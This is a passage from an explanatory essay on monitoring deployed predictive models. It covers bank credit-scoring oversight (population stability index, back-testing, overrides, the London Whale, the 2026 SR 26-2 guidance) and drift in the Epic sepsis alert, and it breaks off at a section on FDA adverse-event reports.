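A fixed threshold is still useful because a large bank cannot investigate every statistically significant shift and needs some rule for which ones are big enough to matter. However, a population stability index (PSI) of 0.10 does not correspond to any particular amount of harm.

The PSI doesn't even distinguish a shift that lowers defaults from one that raises them. Suppose that 10% of borrowers in the low band default, 4% in the middle band and 1% in the high band. With the expected shares, 4.9% of all borrowers would default. The shift in the table would reduce this to 4.0%. The opposite shift, with 40% of borrowers in the low band and 20% in the high band, would increase it to 5.8%. The PSI is 0.069 in both cases.

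Now suppose that the shares stay at exactly 30%, 40% and 30%, but an employer closes and defaults in the middle band double from 4% to 8%. The overall default rate rises to 6.5%, and the PSI is zero. The formula contains only the shares of people in each band, so no change in what happens to those people can affect it. As evidence about this kind of harm, a stable PSI has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a bank that sent its supervisor nothing else would be sending reporting theatre. (Clinical models have the same difficulty.)

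A high PSI is more useful because it shows, long before anyone defaults, that the bank is lending to people unlike those in the data used to build the model. The OCC described a case in which this would have helped. A bank mailed offers to people within a range of scores, and those who accepted repaid about as well as the model had predicted for their scores. But people with weak scores accepted more often than expected and people with strong scores less often, so total losses were far higher than forecast. The bank could have seen the problem as soon as the replies came in by checking what share of them fell in each score band, but checking defaults within each band would not have revealed it.

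### Waiting for borrowers to default

Detecting the doubled defaults requires an outcomes analysis. The standard kind is back-testing, in which the bank compares its forecasts with what happened during a period not used to build the model. The comparison must cover the same length of time as the forecast, so if the model predicts default within 18 months, the bank has to wait 18 months to check the prediction.

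Suppose the bank lends to 10,000 new cardholders a month. The model predicts 490 defaults among them, and if defaults were independent, the count would fall between about 448 and 532 in 95% of months. If defaults in the middle band double, the count rises to about 650 and the model clearly fails the back-test. In practice the range should be wider, because a recession causes many people to default at once. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore advised banks to investigate whether a gap between predicted and actual defaults comes from chance, a missing factor or some other fault in the model.

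The delay in seeing how loans perform is a bigger problem than the statistics. According to the OCC, a borrower's creditworthiness normally takes up to 18 to 24 months to become apparent. By the time the first affected group has an 18-month record, the hypothetical bank has lent to 180,000 people and can expect about 2,900 more defaults than it forecast.

SR 11-7 recommended shortening the wait with "early warning" measures that begin soon after a model's launch. A bank could count borrowers who miss a payment in their first three months. If 1% of the 4,000 new borrowers in the middle band normally do so, the bank expects 40 a month. The formula used for heart attacks requires only about nine expected events to detect a doubling, so one month's borrowers would be enough, provided that early missed payments rise along with eventual defaults. They may not, since someone can pay on time for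 a year and then lose their job, so the agencies regarded these measures as a way to complement back-testing rather than replace it.

Banks can also choose an outcome test that the model is likely to pass. The OCC noted that model developers often call a model valid as long as it still ranks people correctly. In the OCC's example, a score of 200 once meant 60 good accounts for every bad one and now means only 30. If the odds have halved at every score, people with higher scores are still safer and the model ranks people as well as before, even though bad accounts have roughly doubled. The invented bank's model would also pass, because its bands now default at 10%, 8% and 1%, still in the right order. A supervisor who receives only a ranking measure needs to ask for the number of defaults too.

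### The applicants whom the bank rejected

Back-testing covers only the applicants the bank approved. If the model rejects someone who would have repaid, the bank has no repayment record to reveal the mistake. BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study* explains that lenders fill this gap with assumptions about how rejected applicants would have behaved, and that the less accurate those assumptions are, the weaker the scoring system is.

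This makes errors that hurt the bank much easier to detect than errors that hurt applicants. Suppose a software change misreads the income of people with two employers and gives them low scores. The bank rejects 1,000 of them who would have repaid. Defaults among approved borrowers stay the same, so the back-test shows no problem. The PSI might rise if the bank calculates it for all applicants, but it may not if the bank includes only approved borrowers, as in the example above. The rejected applicants could not tell that their rejections were part of a pattern.

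BankersOnline reports that some high-volume lenders have tested their assumptions by briefly approving everyone, with very low credit limits for people they would normally have rejected. Approving a random sample would be cheaper. If a bank approved 500 randomly chosen applicants from below its cut-off with a limit of $500 each, and 10% defaulted on the full amount, it would lose $25,000 and would know that group's default rate to within about 2.6 percentage points. The defaults would also damage the borrowers' credit records. But without an experiment like this, neither the bank nor its supervisor can measure how many creditworthy people the model rejects.

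### When staff overrule the score

Overrides in lending come in two directions. In a high-side override, staff reject someone whose score is above the cut-off. In a low-side override, they approve someone whose score is below it. The OCC defined the rates as follows:

high-side override rate = rejections above the cut-off / all applicants above the cut-off

low-side override rate = approvals below the cut-off / all applicants below the cut-off

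Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 700 score above a cut-off of 210 and 300 score below it. Staff reject 35 of the 700 and approve 15 of the 300, so the high-side and low-side rates are both 5%. The bank could report a low-side rate of 1.5% by dividing the 15 approvals by all 1,000 applicants.

A bank can also lower its override figure by redefining the cut-off. Some banks sent everyone with a score between, say, 190 and 210 to an analyst and left these cases out of the override count. If 10 of the 15 low-side approvals fell in that range, the bank would report 5 overrides instead of 15. The OCC considered this inappropriate and told banks to use the upper score as the cut-off.

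SR 11-7 treated a high override rate as a sign that the model may need rebuilding, especially if the overrides consistently improve results. When staff approve applicants the model would have rejected (low-side overrides), the bank can easily check the results by seeing how many default. It can't do this when staff reject applicants the model would have approved (high-side overrides), because it never learns whether they would have repaid. Low-side results are also a poor guide to how other rejected applicants would have performed, since staff pick the people they expect to do well.

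The reasons for overrides therefore matter as much as their number. The OCC distinguished between overrides required by bank policy, overrides based on information missing from the model (such as a large deposit at the bank), and intuitive overrides based on "gut feeling". A rise in overrides based on missing information suggests that the model lacks a useful input. A rise in intuitive overrides may mean that staff have noticed a real problem, or that they are favouring people they like.

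There is no agreed safe override rate. BankersOnline once told a reader that OCC examiners were rumoured to look for discrimination when overrides exceeded 10%, but that the rule appeared nowhere in their procedures. A low rate is also ambiguous, because staff may agree with the model or may have stopped thinking about its recommendations.

Staff tend to challenge a model's errors when those errors hurt them. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that users are less likely to question a result that gives them an advantage. Less than a year later, this problem proved expensive for one of the largest US banks.

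### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Traders in the London branch of its Chief Investment Office had built positions so large that the market nicknamed one trader the London Whale. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is a rare public record of what people inside a bank did with its monitoring reports, although the models involved measured trading risk rather than the creditworthiness of card applicants.

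In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit on value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. At the end of the month the bank introduced a new value-at-risk model for the office. The estimate fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach although the traders had not reduced their positions. JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that a spreadsheet behind the new model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of by their average, so the model understated how much prices were moving.

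A separate risk measure implied that the portfolio could lose more than $6 billion in a year, close to what it eventually lost, but a risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". From January to April the office breached its risk limits more than 330 times. Managers disputed the measures, raised the limits or let the breaches stand. The bank disclosed breaches in its regular reports to the OCC, but the examiners did not follow them up.

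These reports changed sharply as the danger grew, and they reached the supervisor months before the public knew of the losses. As with the trial that revealed rofecoxib's heart risk in 2000, people had the evidence but accepted an innocent explanation for it.

SR 11-7 already contained a way to test that explanation. When a bank adjusts a model, it should run the old and new versions side by side and compare both with what actually happens. If the examiners had insisted on seeing the old value-at-risk figure each week, they would have known that only the measurement had improved. When a bad figure recovers just after someone changes how it is calculated, supervisors of any AI model should ask for the old calculation to continue for a while.

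JPMorgan was also losing its own money, so it had a strong reason to take the warnings seriously. A bank has less reason to do so when a model's errors harm its customers instead.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The main differences are these:

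| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation | "Adverse financial consequences" |
| Intended banks | All supervised banks, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Regular review | At least once a year for each model | Timing depends on the model |
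| Overrides | Banks should analyse the reasons and results | No mention |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |
| Non-compliance | No explicit statement | Will not bring supervisory criticism |

SR 26-2 keeps outcomes analysis, independent challenge and ongoing monitoring. It still covers conventional machine-learning models, including credit scores built with machine learning, but not a language model that reads an application and recommends a decision.

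The agencies justify the change by arguing that practices suited to one bank may be useless at another. Small banks in particular had reason to complain. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agency already had to explain in 2025 that its guidance did not require community banks to validate every model annually. The small number of loans at these banks also supports the agencies' argument. The OCC observed in 1997 that a small lender might need six to 12 months, or longer, to make enough loans for a valid analysis. An annual validation based on a handful of defaults could take up staff time and reveal almost nothing.

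The sentence on non-compliance is also a smaller change than it seems, because the agencies had already said in rules adopted in 2021 that they would not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. SR 26-2 preserves their power to act on violations of law and on unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism.

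Critics reply that the agencies have withdrawn just as banks are adopting the least understood models. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says bankers must resolve many concerns about AI, especially about AI agents, by themselves. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must manage the risks even without guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap a wider set of policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. But Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have usable tools.

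The tailoring argument is persuasive for small banks with simple models. It does little to justify dropping overrides from guidance aimed at the largest banks, which have plenty of data and the staff to analyse it. It also doesn't explain why the guidance excludes generative AI, which the agencies said they left out because the technology is new and changing quickly.

The agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", which the bankers' association welcomed in the ABA Banking Journal (2026). They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. In an earlier request, in March 2021, federal agencies asked lenders and consumer groups how banks used AI, including in deciding whom to lend to, according to regreport.info's *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention* (2021).

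By June 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already asking banks hard questions about AI (Sexton, 2026, *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

The OCC followed on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The title is the current US government's term for what the law calls artificial intelligence. The framework is meant mostly for generative and agentic systems, and the uses it lists include credit decisions. It therefore covers much of what SR 26-2 leaves out, but it creates no obligations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*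 (2026). The law firm adds that monitoring may address average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Monitoring limited to these two could easily miss a slow-onset harm, such as credit becoming slightly harder for one group to get.

### Harm to the bank and harm to its customers

Bank supervisors designed these methods to keep banks solvent. Under SR 26-2, a model that overcharges customers or rejects people who would have repaid may create no model risk unless it costs the bank money. The 2011 definition also focused on harm to the bank, but it included damage to the bank's reputation, which gave examiners a way to treat customer anger as a model problem. The Federal Reserve dropped reputational risk from its examinations in June 2025.

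The interests of bank and customer can diverge even when the model works as intended. The OCC described banks that combined a credit score with a second score predicting who would carry a large unpaid balance. Such a bank would turn away some reliable customers who paid in full each month and accept some riskier ones who were likely to run up debt. If those borrowers pay enough interest, the model can meet the bank's targets for profit and defaults while their debts grow. Back-testing would not reveal this, because a borrower who struggles for years but keeps paying counts as a success.

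Figures for the whole population can also hide harm to a group. Suppose that scores fall sharply for a group making up 10% of applicants, so that its shares in the low, middle and high bands go from 30%, 40% and 30% to 60%, 30% and 10%. The group's own PSI is 0.46, far above the highest customary threshold, but if everyone else stays the same, the PSI for all applicants is 0.004. To see the change, an examiner would need a separate report for each group, and for most loans the bank does not know who belongs to which group.

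Mortgages are the exception, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most large mortgage lenders to report each application, the decision, and the applicant's race, ethnicity and sex. Researchers can use these records to compare rejection rates, but they cannot tell whether a group rejected more often was less creditworthy or the model was wrong about it, because the public version omits credit scores and the data do not include later repayment. For credit cards and most other consumer loans, federal rules generally forbid lenders from asking about race, so analysts have to guess it from surnames and addresses, which adds errors. A rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted in 2023 would extend data collection to small-business loans, but the bureau has postponed it and in November 2025 proposed to narrow it.

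US law prohibits lenders from treating applicants differently because of race, sex and certain other characteristics. For decades, regulators also applied the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking rule can be unlawful if it disproportionately hurts a protected group and the lender cannot justify it. The doctrine suits slow harms from models because it concerns results rather than intentions. Even in 1997, the OCC applied it leniently, accepting any input that was statistically related to repayment and had an understandable connection with an applicant's creditworthiness.

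Federal policy then moved away from the doctrine of disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give its enforcement low priority, and in July the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to declare that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover it.

Different treatment remains illegal, and overrides are one of the best places to find it. Two applicants with the same score get the same answer if the model alone decides, but staff who can overrule the score may favour one of them. In a 1997 bulletin, the OCC told examiners to compare applicants whom staff had approved despite low scores with rejected applicants from protected groups who had similar scores. This comparison requires a record of each override, its reason and the people involved, but no estimate of how rejected applicants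 would have repaid. The OCC withdrew the bulletin in April 2026, on the same day that the new guidance dropped overrides. The law did not change, and examiners can still ask for the records, but banks now have less reason to keep them in a form that allows the comparison.

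## A hospital sepsis alert and the meaning of drift

A bank that approves a loan can wait 18 months and see whether the borrower repays. A hospital model that warns of an illness is harder to check, because doctors act on the warning, and an illness they prevent never appears in the records. The Epic Sepsis Model, an alert system used by hundreds of US hospitals, has this problem. It also illustrates the more common problem of telling whether a change in the patients has made a model worse.

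In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. US hospitals treat about 1.7 million adults a year for it, and each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. An early warning could therefore save lives.

### The Epic Sepsis Model from 2018 to 2026

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, a fixed formula turned each patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. The score was meant to be the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours, according to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

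*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked these scores against 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model ranked patients with an AUROC of 0.63, where chance would give 0.5. Epic's fact sheet had given 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. The 843 cases it caught made up 12% of the flagged stays, which is the alert's precision.

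Much of the gap between the two AUROC figures comes from the definition of sepsis. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection. In a statement quoted by TechTarget, Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a threshold that flags many patients, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That is a benefit, but it amounts to one such patient for every 38 alerts.

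None of this was necessarily drift, since the model may have been poor from the start.

Drift became the issue in April 2020, when Michigan switched off the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had complained that there were too many alerts. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the hospital's AI committee, explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

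In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Between the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case and the fourth week after it, the daily share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Part of the rise came from cancelled operations, which left fewer healthy patients in the hospitals. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have had an alert, their absence would have raised the share to only 14%, and the rest of the rise came from 410 extra alerts a day.

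The share had already reached 15% a week earlier, so a simple chart of alerts might have given Michigan some warning before it acted. However, the researchers did not measure accuracy, and the extra alerts could have been correct because the remaining patients were sicker. It is therefore impossible to tell from the published counts whether the model had become less accurate.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses decision trees instead of a fixed formula, and each hospital can train it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems:

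| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Precision when catching 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 is clearly better, but staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. The cut-off score that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a supervisor cannot assume that a score means the same thing in two hospitals. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

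### Three kinds of drift

Let X stand for what a model knows about a patient, and Y for whether the patient develops sepsis. Three things can then change:

- the inputs, P(X), as when a hospital takes over a rural clinic and its patients become older
- the frequency of the outcome, P(Y), as when sepsis becomes more common
- the relation between them, P(Y given X), as when a fever stops being a good sign of bacterial infection

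Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and an alert that goes off for everyone with a fever. At first, 200 patients have a fever, and 40 of them have sepsis. Another 8 patients have sepsis without a fever.

| | Alerts | Sepsis with an alert | Sepsis without an alert | Precision | Share of cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 200 | 40 | 8 | 20% | 83% |
| Inputs change: fevers double, same risk for each patient | 400 | 80 | 6 | 20% | 93% |
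| Outcome frequency changes: sepsis doubles, same symptoms | 232 | 80 | 16 | 34% | 83% |
| Relation changes: most fevers are now viral | 200 | 10 | 8 | 5% | 56% |

Someone who saw only the number of alerts would be alarmed when fevers doubled, even though the alert was working as well as before. They would not notice when fevers became mostly viral and precision fell by three quarters.

Outcome labels, meaning records of who developed sepsis, would reveal all three changes. Without them, an analyst can measure changes in the inputs and the model's scores but can only infer how common sepsis is. If we assume that 83% of septic patients and 17% of the others still have fevers, 232 fevers imply about 96 cases of sepsis. But the extra fevers could also come from a cold going round the wards. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas,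 2021) points out that such assumptions are unverifiable and often unrealistic, since a flu season or a mutating virus can change both the frequency of a disease and its symptoms.

If the inputs stay the same, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes can't be detected without labels. Such changes are common in medicine. Finlayson and colleagues describe how statins made older models of heart risk inaccurate, and how more sensitive blood tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, changed what a detectable level means.

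### Why drift alarms and harm often come apart

A model's overall error rate is an average over different types of patient, so any change in it has two parts:

change in error rate = Σ (new shareᵢ − old shareᵢ) × old errorᵢ + Σ new shareᵢ × (new errorᵢ − old errorᵢ)

An input monitor, like the population stability index, measures only changes in the share of patients of each type. Suppose type A's share falls by 20 percentage points and type B's rises by the same amount. If the model is wrong about 5% of both types, the overall error rate stays the same. If it is wrong about 2% of type A and 12% of type B, the overall error rate rises by two percentage points. The monitor gives the same reading in both cases. Its reading also doesn't change when the model's error rate changes within a type.

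*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of mismatch in chest X-rays. The experiments used 239,235 images taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020, and a model that looks for 14 conditions. The drift detector compressed each image into 512 numbers, added the model's 14 outputs, and tested whether recent images differed from earlier ones. It detected a change when COVID-19 arrived, although the model's average AUROC hardly changed.

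The researchers conclude that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as performance, because tracking performance alone misses drift. A supervisor concerned with harm could instead conclude that the detector raised an alarm about a model that was working as well as before. But the stable AUROC is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because COVID-19 was not one of the 14 conditions, software had extracted the reference diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and an average over 14 conditions can hide a decline in one of them.

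The detector's sensitivity also depended on things unrelated to harm. With 500 images in each sample, it never reliably detected an increase in the proportion of men. With 4,000, it reliably detected the increase once it reached 40%. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in patients over 65. A small hospital's drift report could therefore show no drift just because the hospital takes few X-rays, and a change among older patients might go undetected for longer than one among younger patients.

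Kore and colleagues identify one way a drift alarm protects patients even when measured performance is stable. Suppose a model is wrong for 7% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital checks it each month on 90 men and 10 women to match its patient mix. The measured error rate is 8.3%. If the hospital's patients become 90% female, the real error rate rises to 18.7%, but the monthly check still gives 8.3% until the hospital changes the sample.

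Some newer methods try to separate harmful from harmless drift without labels. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) looks for growing disagreement between models. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests a detector for models that make predictions from tables of data. The basic detector raised an alarm in 80% of harmful shifts, but also in 50% of harmless ones. A revised version, which also required the model's confidence to fall, raised an alarm in 77% of harmful shifts and 17% of harmless ones. The basic detector was therefore 1.6 times as likely to raise an alarm for a harmful shift as for a harmless one (a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.50), and the revised detector was about 4.5 times as likely (0.77/0.17).

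That is a big improvement, since an alarm is now worth investigating. But the alarm still depends on the model losing confidence when it starts making mistakes. Confidence also collapsed during one harmless shift in bank marketing data, and the false alarms continued. It is more dangerous when confidence stays high despite mistakes. A model that still treats every fever as probable sepsis will be just as confident after most fevers have become viral. The paper proves that the loss of accuracy depends on something "no label-free statistic can see".

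Drift can also come from a fault in the data rather than a change in the patients. For example, a software update might start recording temperatures in different units. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, reproduce an observed shift on older data with known outcomes to estimate how much it worsens the model's performance and how much a repair would help. In their experiments, treating population changes and data faults separately generally improved both estimates. The distinction matters because a hospital can't reverse a change in its patients, but it can repair a faulty data feed in a day.

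### Testing whether the error rate has risen

With at least some labels, a supervisor can ask the more useful question of whether the model now makes more mistakes. In the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, the user chooses a tolerance in advance and raises an alarm when

lower bound on current error > upper bound on original error + tolerance

Like the sequential tests for drug harms, this test limits the risk of a false alarm no matter how often someone checks. It needs labels, though they can arrive late.

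In an experiment on distorted images of handwritten digits, the test did not flag most distortions and consistently raised an alarm for only one, a sideways shift of the image. This shift is arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye, so a reviewer judging the drift by eye would have worried about the wrong distortions.

The method has two weaknesses for detecting slow harms. The first is uncertainty about the model's original error rate. In one simulation, a test on 1,000 cases left a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the measured error rate was 10% and the tolerance is 5 points, an alarm requires the lower bound on the current error rate to exceed 17.5%. A model whose error rate has risen to 16% is past the tolerance, but the method will probably never detect it, however many new cases come in. Only a larger test before launch would reduce that margin.

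The other weakness is that when conditions keep changing, the test uses the average error since launch. If a model's error rate is 10% for two years and then jumps to 20%, the average will take another two years to reach 15%. Starting a fresh test at regular intervals avoids this but causes an occasional false alarm. Even then, smaller increases in errors take longer to detect on average, as Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) note in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*.

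Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels needed. A second model guesses the labels for many unlabelled cases, and a few real labels correct its mistakes:

estimated error = error by guessed labels, all unlabelled cases + (true error − error by guessed labels, labelled cases)

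If the guesses imply an error rate of 8% in both sets of cases but the real labels give 12%, the estimate is 8% + (12% − 8%) = 12%. A poor second model doesn't bias the result, but a better one makes the estimate more precise.

They tested this on an image classifier as the images gradually became noisier, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and a method using only the labelled images at about step 800, so the combined method cut the delay by about a fifth. A method using no labels raised no alarm during the experiment. In a similar test on a language model answering questions, the combined method cut the delay from about 250 steps to 220.

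### When treatment hides the outcome

All of these tests assume that the labels record what the model was built to predict, but a sepsis alert that works makes this assumption false.

Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients who each have a 20% risk of sepsis. Without treatment, 200 would develop it and the alert's precision would be 20%. If prompt care prevents half of these cases, 100 patients develop sepsis and the measured precision is 10%. The model's scores are as good as before, but the hospital's report makes the model look half as precise.

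A supervisor who saw only the 10% precision could not tell this success from a failure in which the flagged patients' risk had fallen to 10% and staff were ignoring the alerts. Harm could also look like progress. If nurses grow tired of alerts and stop responding, measured precision climbs back from 10% to 20% while 100 more patients develop sepsis.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured this effect in simulations where the model's true accuracy never changed. The model appeared worse as its alerts prevented more cases. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, measured precision was about 65% too low in relative terms, and the measured share of cases caught was about 40% too low.

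The bias can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which helps to make the alert count as correct. They acknowledge that this could have inflated version 2's results, although sepsis rates stayed at their historical level and all four health systems had already been using version 1. The effect can be worse when a model predicts that a patient will die. If doctors therefore withhold treatment, the patient's death makes the model look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) argues for judging models by their effect on decisions and patients, as well as by their accuracy.

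### Recovering the risk without treatment

The least intrusive remedy is to record who received treatment and when, and then add back the cases that it prevented. For alerts, the correction that Ansari and colleagues derive amounts to

precision without treatment = measured precision + cases prevented by alerts / number of alerts

If the alerts led doctors to treat all 1,000 patients and treatment cut each patient's risk by ten percentage points, the alerts prevented 100 cases and the corrected precision is 10% + 100/1,000 = 20%. But if treatment actually cut risk by only five points, the corrected precision should be 15%. The hospital therefore needs a reliable estimate of how well treatment works, which is difficult to get because doctors treat the patients they are most worried about. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, but Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes.

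Simply adding treatment as another model input can make the predictions worse. Treated patients are usually sicker, so the model may associate treatment with danger and raise their scores just as their real risk falls.

A hospital could instead hold back a random selection of alerts and see what happens to those patients. In the example, holding back 100 of the 1,000 alerts would directly measure the true precision to within about eight percentage points, but it would lead to 20 cases of sepsis instead of 10. About 10% of the septic patients in the validation of version 2 died in hospital, so ten extra cases might mean one extra death.

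Detecting small changes this way would be much harder to justify. The hospital would need to hold back about 83 alerts to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in true precision from 20% to 10%. For a fall from 20% to 18%, it would need to hold back about 2,400, which would lead to roughly 240 extra cases of sepsis.

Withholding the alert harms patients only if the alert works. If nobody knows whether it does, withholding it is not clearly more harmful than sending it, because unnecessary alerts distract nurses and can lead to unnecessary antibiotics. The dilemma worsens as evidence of benefit grows, because that is when treatment distorts the figures most and withholding alerts does the most harm.

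The best time to randomise is therefore at the start. A hospital group that cannot install an alert everywhere at once can choose the order by lottery and compare patients in the early and late hospitals. Some patients wait longer for a useful tool, but that would happen under any gradual rollout. This comparison measures whether the alert helps patients, which accuracy alone cannot establish. It doesn't detect drift that begins years later, when every hospital has the alert and no comparison group is left. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, with neither influencing care, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

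### Telling harmful drift from harmless drift

A drift figure on its own leaves most of the possible explanations open. Adding two outcome measures narrows them down considerably:

| What has happened | Input drift | Sepsis among patients with alerts | Sepsis among patients whose alerts were held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| More patients of a kind the model handles well | Yes | Similar | Similar |
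| A given score now means a lower risk | Perhaps none | Falls | Falls |
| Treatment has improved | None | Falls | Similar |
| Staff have stopped responding to alerts | None | Rises | Similar |

If the hospital cannot ethically withhold alerts, the last column has to come from the treatment correction. The supervisor then needs the time of each alert and treatment, and the hospital's assumption about how well treatment works. The supervisor should also ask how much the answer would change if that assumption were wrong.

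Supervisors can also track the rate of sepsis among patients without alerts. If the model affects care only through its alerts, it does not change what happens to these patients, and Ansari and colleagues show that treatment does not distort the share of them who stay free of sepsis. A rise in sepsis in this group means more missed cases, though it may reflect sicker patients as well as a worse model. The rate can't be used to detect an increase in false alarms, and hospital records tend to omit sepsis that nobody recognised. A supervisor could have doctors review a random sample of charts from patients without alerts, but if 2% of those patients have sepsis, the doctors must read 1,000 charts to find about 20 cases.

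The supervisor also needs the original error rate and its margin of uncertainty, a tolerance fixed in advance, and results broken down by patient group. A dated list of changes to software, laboratory tests, diagnostic codes and treatment guidelines would help explain an alarm and give the supervisor a reason to check outcomes after a change that didn't trigger one.

*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a Stanford policy brief by Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide continuous monitoring. A vendor would still need each hospital's records of treatments and outcomes. Because hospitals now train version 2 on their own patients, good results at one hospital are little evidence of how well the model works at another.

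## What adverse-event reports show about AI medical devices

The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 medical devices that use AI, according to Yesil (2026) in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*. Most of them analyse medical images. The FDA rarely receives the outcome data that would show whether such a device was performing worse over time. Its main tool for monitoring devices on the market is MAUDE (the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database), which holds reports of individual events.

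### Who must report, and what

MAUDE resembles the databases of suspected drug reactions that revealed so little about rofecoxib, but the law makes some of its reports compulsory. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, set out the rules. Manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals must file reports, while doctors and patients may. A manufacturer must report:

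- a death that its device may have caused or contributed to
- a serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to
- a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again

The manufacturer normally has 30 days to report an adverse event, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Events caused by user error count as adverse events too. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, so the FDA may never learn of a fault that has not yet hurt anyone unless staff choose to report it.

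The number of reports is a poor guide to the number of events. Manufacturers of some devices may combine similar malfunctions into one summary report. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 552 of 903 AI devices were eligible for such reporting. MAUDE also doesn't record how often devices are used. *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) collected 8,617 reports on devices that pull blood clots out of arteries, but could calculate only events per year of reporting, not events per procedure. The paper also warns that some manufacturers report more readily than others.

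### What the reports on AI devices contain

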